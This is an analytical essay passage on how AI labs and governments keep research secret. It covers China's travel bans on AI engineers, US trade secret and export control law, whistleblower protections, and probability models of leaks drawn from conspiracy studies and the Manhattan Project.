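Just Security also cites a tracker from the think tank MacroPolo that covers researchers who published at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS in 2024. According to the tracker, 38 percent of them had taken their undergraduate degrees in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. A first degree roughly indicates where someone grew up, but not their present nationality or employer. The same article says that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions. That seems too high for the whole field, given how many researchers Chinese companies and universities employ, so the figure probably describes a more selective group.

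Individual labs do not publish figures on nationality. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) cites government data showing that Anthropic had 219 people approved for H-1B visas, a temporary permit for skilled foreign workers, between the fiscal years 2021 and 2026. That number equals about 4 percent of the company's 5,300 employees, but it leaves out permanent residents, holders of other visas and anyone in a foreign office, and it may include people who have since left. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that the government might single out its staff for immigration or visa action because of the company's positions on AI policy. A government can thus have considerable power over a foreign researcher's career without employing that person or giving them a security clearance, although visa rules were not designed to keep secrets.

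The wartime bomb project also depended on foreigners, who worked at sites the Army controlled, but the American government does not have that control over a private AI lab in San Francisco.

### Travel limits in China

China has gone further in controlling researchers who work for private companies. According to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), by May 2026 the government was reportedly preventing senior AI engineers from going abroad, out of concern that Western companies would recruit them. *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026), an article in the Slovenian technology magazine Monitor, reports that at the end of September the restrictions covered founders of promising startups, managers, and leading researchers at companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. These people needed permission from the central authorities in Beijing even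 for a short private trip, and the government had recently extended the rule to their spouses and children.

A separate and broader set of rules took effect on September 15. *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026), an AFP report, describes exit bans for citizens whom officials consider a danger to the country's industrial or technological security. Officials can act on a suspicion that someone has broken export control or technology trade rules. *China Tightens Travel Rules, Imposes Exit Bans* (Pandey, 2026) notes that analysts worry about how much the rules could cover. An engineer who cannot tell which conversations with a foreign colleague break the rules may avoid them all, which would protect secrets but hinder research.

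Beijing identified a small group of researchers whose knowledge it considered valuable and controlled their movement at the border. It did not need to hire them or put them through anything like an American clearance. The Soviet Union lost its centrifuge secrets when it let Gernot Zippe go home, and a travel ban is meant to prevent that kind of loss. Restricting spouses and children also makes defection less likely, since a researcher allowed to take one trip might have to leave a family behind.

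The ban does much less to prevent other leaks. Someone who cannot leave China can still change jobs within it, talk to a visitor or send a message abroad. The researchers' employers may also want to publish. DeepSeek has released the weights of its best-known models for anyone to download, so in its case the government is mainly protecting unpublished know-how and the people who have it. An exit ban also cannot hold back Chinese researchers who already live in the United States, and it gives them a reason not to visit home, because they might not be allowed to leave again.

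## What can bind an AI researcher to secrecy

The United States has no exit ban for AI researchers. A researcher at a San Francisco lab who learns a cheaper way to train models can fly to Beijing or take a job at another lab without asking an official, but may not take the employer's secrets along. That duty comes from a contract, from trade secret law and, if the 
person receiving the secret is a foreigner, sometimes from export controls. In most cases the employer has to enforce it, usually after the secret has been taken.

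### Confidentiality agreements and the right to leave

A confidentiality agreement binds only the people who sign it, not someone who overhears the secret. If a signer breaks it, the employer can fire that person, sue for damages, or ask a judge for an injunction ordering the person to return the files and stop using them. Breaking the agreement is not in itself a crime.

Judges also distinguish an employer's secrets from the general skill that people acquire at work and may use anywhere. The two are hard to separate in AI research. Someone who has spent two years on reinforcement learning knows which ideas failed and will avoid them at the next lab without needing any documents from the last one. Failed experiments can be trade secrets, but the old employer would struggle to prove that a researcher had used knowledge of them to avoid repeating them.

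Employers in many states use noncompete agreements to bar people from working for a rival for a time. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, has voided most such agreements since 1872. A law in force since 2024 extends the ban to agreements signed in other states. The main exception covers owners who sell their business, so a lab that buys a startup can still restrict the startup's founders.

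The California rule helps knowledge spread. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that it helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, because engineers who changed jobs brought know-how with them. Some courts in other states will delay a job change even without a noncompete. In 1995 a federal appeals court upheld an order keeping a PepsiCo manager out of a similar job at Quaker Oats for several months, on the theory that he would inevitably rely on what he knew of PepsiCo's plans. California's courts rejected that theory in 2002, so an employer there must show more than that a departing employee knows its secrets.

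A contract can give employees a financial reason to stay silent. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and its paperwork allowed it to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. It dropped the practice after Vox reported on it that May. Employees with most of their wealth in those shares may have feared losing them more than they feared a lawsuit.

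### The Economic Espionage Act and Linwei Ding

Congress made stealing trade secrets a federal crime in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. The act applies to anyone, whether or not they have signed an agreement. One of its two offenses, economic espionage, is stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or an organization or agent that the government controls. The other, ordinary theft of trade secrets, is stealing one with the intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically, while intending or knowing that the theft will harm the owner.

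Federal prosecutors brought both charges against Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files covered the hardware and software for training AI rather than a finished model: Google's own chips, the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, and a specialized network card. During this time, Ding was discussing a senior job at one Chinese startup and founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

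According to the 2024 indictment, Ding pasted material from Google's files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded them. Google did not notice for more than a year. When it detected a later upload in December 2023, Ding told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his own work. Google searched his network history only after it learned, weeks later, that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his own startup. The logs showed the earlier uploads and were good enough to convict him, but they had not stopped him from taking the material.

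In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on all fourteen counts, seven for each offense. The jury reached its verdict in three hours, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). An FBI official called the verdict the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts on August 20, less than seven months after the verdict, because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). They had shown the jury his application to a government talent program in Shanghai, which described his plan to help China reach the international level in computing power. The judge called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according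 to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

The theft convictions stood, and each carried a maximum of ten years in prison. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year minus a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Ding is appealing. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in October that the State Department had also sanctioned his business network. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists the five targets as his startup, the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus, two of its funds and a company that one of the funds owns. Americans may no longer buy significant stakes in them.

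David Greenglass, the Army machinist who spied at Los Alamos, was sentenced to fifteen years in prison. He had knowingly helped a foreign power, and Chhabria found no proof that Ding had, so comparing their sentences doesn't show how valuable the secrets were. The definition of the crime also matters. Someone who discloses Restricted Data risks ten years if they merely had reason to believe it would be used to a foreign nation's advantage. The Shanghai application might well have met that test.

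### xAI's suits against an engineer and a rival

Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has let owners sue in federal court over stolen secrets. They can win an injunction and damages, which a judge may triple if the theft was willful and malicious. In extraordinary cases they can have the material seized before the defendant hears about the suit. The act doesn't let a judge keep people out of a job merely because of what they know. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attributes the growth of these suits in AI to fierce competition for engineers and a shortage of other legal protection for the technology.

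In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives left xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, nearly all of them for OpenAI. xAI accused one senior engineer, Xuechen Li, of copying its entire source code to a personal cloud account after accepting a job at OpenAI. According to its complaint, xAI discovered the upload about two weeks later in a routine review of its security software's logs. Courthouse News reports that xAI accused another engineer of copying files that included a recording of a meeting with Musk.

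xAI sued Li in August 2025 and got help quickly. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that his lawyer accepted at a hearing on September 2 that a temporary restraining order was coming, but worried that parts of it could make Li incriminate himself in a possible criminal case. The order by the US District Court for the Northern District of California barred Li from using or passing on xAI's confidential information. It also kept him out of his own existing devices and accounts, although he could buy new ones. OpenAI withdrew its job offer. Li denies wrongdoing, and that suit continues.

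xAI had far less success against OpenAI, which it sued that September. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026, writing that "mere possession of trade secrets is not sufficient to constitute misappropriation". xAI tried again, concentrating on a presentation that Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. On June 15 Lin dismissed the case for good. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports her reasoning that employers routinely ask candidates about past work, and that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential or knew that he might have. OpenAI said that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets.

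As The Next Web's *Musk's trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026) notes, AI companies constantly recruit from one another, so the ruling protects an ordinary part of their business. The ruling also means that a lab needs evidence of what happened inside its rival before it can use a lawsuit to seek more. The law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that such evidence is scarce because nobody can tell from a chatbot's answers whether particular stolen code helped to produce them. The code's owner would need the rival's training data, development history and internal systems, and even those might not settle the matter.

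Apple is now pursuing a similar case against OpenAI over consumer hardware. The Irish Times' *Apple sues OpenAI and two former employees for alleged theft* (2026) reports Apple's allegation that a former employee kept a company laptop and used a login bug to download dozens of confidential files. OpenAI countersued on November 27, 2026, saying that 400 people had left Apple to work for it. Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026) quotes OpenAI's accusation that Apple uses employment practices to "trap" those who leave. Apple denies this. If suits like these frighten people who have taken nothing, they protect secrets partly by deterring lawful job changes, which California's noncompete rule is supposed to protect.

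### Secrets that the trade secret statutes miss

Independent discovery is a defense against a trade secret claim, and a federal appeals court whose decisions bind federal judges in California recently made it easier to use. Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict* reports that the court ordered a new trial in a case about industrial equipment because the jury had been told that the defendant must prove the claimed secrets could have been lawfully discovered. Because so many people work on the same problems in AI, an accused lab will often have a plausible account of how its own staff made the discovery.

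A researcher who gives a secret away is harder to prosecute than one who sells it, because the theft offense requires an intent to benefit someone economically. Suppose the researcher from the opening section, who found that a model could guide beginners through a step in making a pathogen, posts the finding because he believes the public ought to know. He isn't selling it or using it to start a company. A prosecutor could argue that other labs stood to gain, but that argument would be weak.

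The pathogen result may not be a trade secret, because a trade secret must have economic value that comes from other people not knowing it. A cheaper training method clearly has such value. The pathogen result might embarrass the company or attract regulators, but a competitor would pay little for it. The researcher's contract would probably still cover the result, so the company could sue for breach, but it might have no measurable loss to recover.

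Once the finding reaches a journalist, the company has even less power. In 1999 a federal judge in Michigan refused to stop Robert Lane, who ran a website about Ford, from publishing the carmaker's internal documents. Lane had signed no agreement with Ford, and the judge concluded that an injunction would be an unconstitutional prior restraint. Howard Morland was in a similar position in 1979, but the government persuaded a judge to stop him from publishing for six months.

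The owner of a trade secret can publish it, even after years of defending it in court. Publication ends the legal protection for everyone, including any partner who paid for access.

### Whistleblowers

Some disclosures are legal even if the employer forbids them. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a person may reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Because a model can become dangerous without anybody breaking a law, this protection does not cover every warning a researcher might want to give.

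California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further for some employees of frontier AI developers. It voids contracts and policies that prevent them from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and it prohibits retaliation. A catastrophe means, roughly, a single incident that causes more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists but does not have to be right.

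The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers such a risk while fixing a server may have to rely on older, more general laws. The protection is also limited to reports made to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act, so the researcher with the pathogen result could take it to the attorney general but not to a newspaper. This seems a reasonable compromise for hazardous information, since it lets researchers warn someone who can act without informing everyone who could misuse it.

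A right to report is worth less if employees who use it lose their jobs and spend years in court. In June 2026 a former xAI engineer sued the company in California, claiming it fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about the safety and bias of its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.

### Export controls and the colleague at the next desk

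Export controls are most like the nuclear rules, because a government enforces them for reasons of national security. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods, software and technology need a license for which countries. Its rules apply to individuals as well as companies. A willful violation can bring up to twenty years in prison, twice the maximum for stealing a trade secret, and the bureau can impose civil penalties without proving intent.

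Under the deemed export rule, an American who explains a controlled chipmaking process to a Chinese colleague has exported it to China, even if both are in the United States. The rule does not treat permanent residents of the United States as foreign. According to Just Security, each license application covers one employee and includes a résumé, which officials assess for the risk that the technology will be diverted. The employee has to stay away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Some exceptions cover citizens of partner countries, but no comparable one covers citizens of China.

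Employers in other industries restrict access to controlled information with a technology control plan, a written procedure that sets out who may see what and covers physical security, screening, training and self-checks. An AI lab would have to adapt such a plan because its models can generate controlled information that nobody at the lab has written down. A log of who opened stored files, which a defense contractor can keep, would not capture that information. Just Security therefore recommends logging prompts to the lab's internal models and the models' outputs.

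The deemed export rule depends on the listener's nationality, so it does not stop an American from telling another American, even a careless one. It also applies only to technology that the government controls, and most methods for training language models have not been controlled. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. For most of the AI boom, therefore, an American lab could generally show a foreign employee its methods and weights without a license.

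### Published and fundamental research

These rules generally stop applying to controlled technology once its owner publishes it. A company therefore needs no license to post a technique where everyone in China can read it, even though one of its engineers may need a license to explain the same technique to a Chinese colleague. The State Department's separate rules for weapons technology are stricter.

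The exclusion reflects a dispute from the early 1980s, when officials feared that the Soviet Union was collecting American research from journals and conferences. In August 1982 the Defense Department objected to papers at an optics conference in San Diego, and scientists withdrew about a hundred of them. A National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, then concluded that open research made up only a small part of what the Soviets were obtaining.

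In September 1985 President Ronald Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189, or NSDD-189, which largely followed the panel's thinking. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and contrasts it with proprietary research. Under the directive, fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and the government should use classification if it needs to control such research when it is federally funded. The directive exempts restrictions set by law, so it did not lift the controls on Restricted Data.

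The Commerce Department's regulations apply a similar test to research that the government does not fund. Results count as fundamental research only if the researchers have accepted no commercial or security limits on publishing them. A university group that plans to publish is therefore mostly free of export controls, while a frontier lab's confidential work on controlled subjects is subject to them until the lab decides to publish it.

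A president could withdraw NSDD-189 because it is an executive policy, not a statute. Officials would then also have to rewrite the regulations and defend them against the constitutional objections that any limit on publishing research would face.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get an export license before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. The order applied to foreigners both abroad and inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

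Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the shutdown the next day. The company's foreign staff also lost access, though some of them had presumably helped build the models.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, gives two official reasons for the order: a general concern about technologies essential to national security, and a disagreement over a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards that adversaries might exploit. Anthropic and the administration had already been fighting over military uses of the company's models, and the government had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. RUSI sees the order partly as a show of what Washington could do to an AI company.

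The legal basis was a power to "inform" a company that a particular export needs a license, without first writing a public rule. Officials had often used it to stop sales of chip equipment to specific Chinese customers with possible links to weapons of mass destruction. Just Security explained at the time that using it against every foreign national was unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says it was also unprecedented to apply export controls to models and to providing access to them. A customer who queries Fable 5 receives an answer but not the weights, and Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports doubts about whether the law covers mere use.

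Negotiations took about two weeks. The department first authorized some trusted partners, and on June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely, citing his department's evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his statement, which freed deemed exports from the license requirement, so foreign employees could use the models again. Anthropic said that Fable 5 would be back worldwide the next day. The withdrawal applied only to these models and did not settle the legal questions. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW.

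On June 12 the American government sent a letter that restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 for eighteen days. That was more control than one would expect it to have over a private AI lab where it had no clearances or contracts. But the order only restricted access to a product, and Anthropic's researchers still knew how to train a model. A French researcher locked out of Fable 5 could still have joined a lab in Paris and worked from memory. The order was also far too broad to work as a secrecy rule, since it cut off American customers along with the foreigners it was aimed at. A government that wanted to keep a similar order in place for long would have to make labs sort their staff and users by nationality.

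### What a company has reason to guard

The Atomic Energy Act requires officials to judge publication by its effect on the common defense and security. A company guards information that gives it an advantage, which may be harmless or even something the public would be safer knowing. For example, a lab that finds a better way to stop models from helping with pathogens can gain customers by keeping the method secret, though everyone else would benefit if its rivals used it too. The same lab might publish an alarming test result because it makes the model look powerful.

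Sometimes the two motives lead to the same decision. Suppose a lab lets an outside evaluator measure how much AI is speeding up the lab's research. The evaluator publishes an estimate, but the lab redacts most of the supporting evidence, saying it could help other developers move faster.

There is a reasonable safety argument for redacting instructions on how to use AI to speed up AI research. If AI can do this, the instructions would help every lab build more capable systems sooner, including labs that take fewer precautions. But a company with a lead over its competitors would want to hide the same instructions, so readers cannot tell from the redactions which motive mattered more.

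In either case, outsiders would learn the estimate, but the redactions would prevent them from checking most of the evidence for it. The evaluator would at least have seen that evidence, so readers would not have to rely on the company's word alone. A few more people would learn the secret under this arrangement, though none would be free to publish it. But the arrangement requires the company's consent, and a company is most likely to refuse when its commercial interest conflicts with public safety.

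Governments also have mixed motives for secrecy. Groves used it to keep Congress away from his budget, and the June order came in the middle of a political quarrel. But a nuclear official who withholds a bomb design for a bad reason is still protecting dangerous information. An AI company's lawyers may spend years protecting something that was never dangerous, while trade secret law may not cover the pathogen result.

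| Tool | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | What it punishes | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | People who signed it | The employer | Breach of a promise | Outsiders, general skill, protected whistleblowing |
| Economic Espionage Act | Anyone | Federal prosecutors | Theft for economic gain or a foreign government | Independent discovery, and probably disclosure without gain |
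| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Anyone | The secret's owner | Wrongful acquisition, use or disclosure | Independent discovery, publication by the owner |
| Export controls | Anyone who exports | Commerce Department and prosecutors | Unlicensed release to foreigners | Uncontrolled, published or fundamental research |
| Nuclear security clearance | Cleared workers | Department of Energy | Doubts about trustworthiness, with loss of access | People who never needed a clearance |
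| Restricted Data penalties | Anyone for the gravest offenses | Federal prosecutors | Harmful disclosure, whoever made the discovery | Constitutional limits, still unsettled |

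## Leakage and the number of holders

Criminal law and lawsuits mostly take effect after a secret has leaked. How likely a secret is to leak depends on how many people hold it, what each of them has access to, and whether any of them has a reason to disclose it. The argument from workforce size is that more holders should mean more leaks. This is true if access and motive stay the same, but both vary enormously from one secret to another.

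### How secrets get out

Some people leak a secret deliberately because they think others should know it. Whether they think so usually depends on what the secret is about. Evidence of wrongdoing or danger troubles people's consciences, but hardly anyone feels a duty to reveal a faster way to train a network. A lab may therefore run a greater risk of a deliberate leak if ten people have such evidence than if a thousand know the training method.

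An insider steals a secret to benefit someone, perhaps a foreign government, a rival or, as with Linwei Ding, the insider's own startup. The risk of such theft depends mostly on how many people have access to the secret. If only twenty people at a lab can copy its model weights, hiring another thousand who can't will do little to increase that risk.

Careless leaks require no motive, so they track the number of people who hold a secret more closely than other leaks do. On the Manhattan Project, carelessness was also far more common than spying, though most of the people who talked carelessly probably had little to give away.

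People also take knowledge to a new employer, often without meaning to disclose anything. The lab's loss depends on how many holders leave each year and where they go. A researcher who moves to a competitor can do much more damage than one who retires with the same knowledge.

### The chance of at least one disclosure

Suppose that N people hold a secret and that each has the same probability, p, of disclosing it within a year, whatever the others do. Each person keeps quiet with probability 1 − p. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so all N keep quiet with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one disclosure in a year is therefore:

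1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one leak is 3 percent for 30 holders, 26 percent for 300 and 95 percent for 3,000. Over several years, N is the number of person-years, so 30 people keeping a secret for ten years run the same risk as 300 people keeping it for one.

When the total risk of a leak is small, it is about equal to the number of holders times the chance that each will talk, so halving either one roughly halves the risk. Halving either one achieves less when a leak is nearly certain. For example, if each holder has a 1 in 1,000 chance of talking, going from 3,000 holders to 1,500 lowers the risk only from 95 to 78 percent.

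Anyone can count the holders of a secret, at least in principle. It is much harder to find a believable value for p.

### Grimes's model of conspiracies

The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate p from conspiracies that insiders had exposed. He wanted to show that a huge scientific fraud, such as a faked moon landing, could not have stayed secret for decades.

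Grimes used the same expression, 1 − (1 − p)^N, but as the average number of exposures per year, φ. If exposures happen at random at that rate, the chance of at least one within t years is 1 − e^(−φt), where e is about 2.718.

He used three cases. For PRISM, the surveillance program that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013, he counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency over six years. For the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis, he counted 6,700 people over 25 years. For the FBI's use of unsound forensic science, he counted 500 people over six years.

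Grimes assumed that each conspiracy had at least an even chance of coming to light by the time it did. This gave him minimum values for p of 4.09 per million people per year for PRISM, 4.20 for Tuskegee and 245 for the FBI laboratory. He used the lowest value because it was the most favorable to the conspirators. The table applies that rate to a five-year secret.

| Holders | Exposures per year (φ) | Chance of exposure in five years, Grimes's model | The same, simple formula |
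|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 2% | 2% |
| 30,000 | 0.115 | 44% | 46% |
| 300,000 | 0.707 | 97% | 99.8% |

The two methods differ for large groups because φ cannot exceed one exposure a year. In Grimes's model, even a conspiracy of unlimited size would have a 37 percent chance of staying secret for a year. Grimes chose p to give 30,000 people a 50 percent chance of exposure within six years, so the 44 percent figure is hardly a prediction.

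By his calculation, no more than about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with less than a 5 percent risk of exposure. If the moon landings had been faked and all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 had known, the chance of exposure would have passed 95 percent in under four years.

### The correction and the criticism

In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, posted three days after the article appeared, a reader using the name nmrqip (2016) pointed out an error in Grimes's model of conspiracies whose members gradually die. His graphs showed the total chance of exposure rising and then falling, which is impossible because a secret that has come out cannot become secret again. His equation treated the survivors at any date as if they had been the only members from the start.

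Grimes accepted the point the same morning. In March, *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the faulty equations with ones that add up the risk over time. The error did not affect groups of constant size, so the figures in the table and his main conclusions stand.

The data are a more serious problem. Martin Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that Grimes had only three cases and had guessed how many people were involved in each. The NSA figure includes janitors, but perhaps only hundreds or even tens of people knew about PRISM. The estimate also depends heavily on which case is used. At the FBI laboratory's rate, a secret held by 1,000 people would have a 66 percent chance of exposure within five years, instead of 2 percent.

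Kurtis Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, added that nobody can count the conspiracies that have never come to light. A sample of only exposed conspiracies will make secrets look harder to keep than they are. Counting too many insiders makes secrets look easier to keep, because it divides each exposure among people who had no secret to reveal. Grimes thought his generous headcounts more than made up for the bias in his sample, but three cases are too few to show whether he was right.

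Hagen also objects to Grimes's assumption that any disclosure by an insider would end a conspiracy. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, described the NSA's access to his company's data in 2006, and two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also disclosed relevant information before Snowden did. Their accounts changed little, whereas Snowden had documents to prove what he said. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals throughout the study. Grimes's rate is therefore for exposures that the public believed and acted on, and disclosures of any kind must be more frequent.

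Despite these problems, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) reused the same rate in the corrected model. The rate may be good enough to rule out a plot involving hundreds of thousands of knowing participants, but it is a poor guide to whether 300 people can keep a training method secret.

### The Los Alamos spies and targeted recruitment

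Wartime Los Alamos had roughly one known spy for every 1,200 person-years, while Grimes's rate is one exposure for every 245,000. At his rate, the laboratory would have had about a 2 percent chance of even one leak during the war, but it had at least four spies.

Part of this 200-fold gap comes from how Grimes counted. If only 150 people at the NSA had known about PRISM, his method would have given almost exactly the Los Alamos rate. The two rates also measure different events. No newspaper printed the bomb's design before Hiroshima, so Los Alamos kept its secret by Grimes's standard, even though the Soviet Union, the government most eager to have the design, already had it.

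A comparison within the Manhattan Project avoids both difficulties. Hanford employed tens of thousands of people, but none of the five known spies worked there. The spies were also not a random sample of employees. Klaus Fuchs and George Koval were already working for the Soviets before they joined the project, so hiring another thousand welders would not have produced another spy like them.

Foreign intelligence services choose whom to approach, which weakens the link between headcount and the risk of a leak. Suppose a service has enough officers to approach twenty employees of a lab each year, and each has a 1 percent chance of agreeing to help. The service then has an 18 percent chance of recruiting at least one, whether the lab employs 200 people or 2,000. A larger staff helps the service mainly by giving it more people to choose from, so it can look for those who are in debt, angry or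 worried about relatives abroad. If that raises each person's chance of agreeing to 3 percent, the service's chance of success rises to 46 percent.

### Whether holders leak independently

The simple formula and Grimes's model both require each holder to act independently. The Los Alamos spies were not entirely independent. David Greenglass, for instance, became a spy through his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Employees of an AI lab share a workplace, a social circle and often a political outlook, so the same event can make many of them want to leak at once.

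When a shared cause prompts people to leak, leaks can occur in fewer years but involve more people. If 1,000 people hold a secret and each independently has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 63 percent. Suppose instead that nobody leaks in normal years, but that one year in ten brings a crisis, such as a scandal over how the company uses its models, which raises each holder's risk to 1 percent. The average yearly risk per person is still 0.1 percent, but nine years in ten pass without a leak, and about ten people leak in a crisis year. A company could easily mistake several quiet years for evidence that its staff are reliable.

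Researchers also leave in groups, as when a founder takes friends along to a startup. Five colleagues who each know part of a method can then rebuild all of it, which none could have done alone.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Daniel Commey, 2026) similarly assumes that the ways an outsider can obtain a restricted AI capability are independent. These include theft, leaks, a rival's release, independent development and distillation (training one model to imitate another's answers). If each route succeeds at random at a steady rate, the overall rate is the sum of the individual rates. Commey acknowledges that assuming independence rules out common shocks, such as a new hacking technique that works against every lab.

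Adding the rates shows that stopping leaks alone may help very little. Commey's baseline assumes that a sophisticated adversary gets an adequate substitute after about a year and three weeks on average. If leaks accounted for a tenth of the total rate, preventing all of them would give the lab about six more weeks.

### Knowledge that documents do not convey

Someone who steals a document may still lack the tacit knowledge needed to use it. Tacit knowledge is skill that people have but cannot fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that bomb design depends so heavily on this knowledge that the ability to design bombs could be lost if designers retired without training successors.

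The two sociologists interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the American weapons laboratories, keeping to unclassified matters. Donald MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) reprints the study. The designers simulated explosions with computer programs of up to a million lines, but said that these left out important physics. They considered a prediction pretty good if the bomb's actual yield came within 25 percent of it. Designers needed judgment to know when to trust the program, and younger ones learned it by working alongside older ones. A newcomer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to put what he knew into a classified textbook and given up.

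By these accounts, the country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s and no more than eighty at the peak in the 1970s. Far fewer people could therefore have passed on the whole skill than had access to the files.

The designers were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests at the time, which gave them a reason to stress their own judgment. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, and also that simple, bulky bombs leave more room for error than the compact ones their interviewees worked on. So they looked at what happened when countries tried to build bombs from other people's designs.

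In June 1945 Fuchs gave the Soviets a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi point out in their Independent article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the Soviets still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. The Soviets spent much of that time producing plutonium in a country devastated by the war, so the delay is only weak evidence that tacit knowledge is important.

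The Livermore laboratory is a better test, because it had access to Los Alamos's written records and to American industry. Its first two bombs failed in the early 1950s. Michael Aaron Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, attributes this partly to inexperience, although Livermore's designers were also trying new materials and methods. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop a weapons program, but will make it slower, more expensive and more prone to early failure.

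### Job moves as a channel for AI know-how

Tacit knowledge does not protect a model's weights, because a thief can run them on suitable hardware without understanding them. It also does little to protect a finding that can be stated in a sentence. It matters more for training a frontier model, because researchers have to judge which results from small experiments will hold at a much larger scale and what to do when a long training run goes wrong.

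A company that wants this skill has good reason to hire someone who has it. Physics laboratories hired for the same reason in the 1930s. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, but other laboratories often could not get their cyclotrons to work without one of his students. When Merle Tuve, a leading experimental physicist, decided to build a cyclotron in Washington, he hired a Berkeley graduate.

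A rough calculation suggests that researchers move to rivals far more often than they spy. Suppose that 200 researchers at Google DeepMind know a method, that a tenth of them leave each year, and that 60 percent of those who leave go to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, roughly in line with the lab's recent record. About twelve people who know the method then join these rivals every year. At the Los Alamos rate, one of the same 200 people would become a spy every six years.

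Most of the twelve may never reveal anything they shouldn't, and some of what they know is general skill that the law lets them use. But one of them would be enough to steer a new team away from a dead end. Hiring is therefore probably the main way know-how passes between American labs, though nobody has measured it. A foreign government may find these people harder to hire and have more use for stolen files, but the files will help it less if it has nobody who can interpret them.

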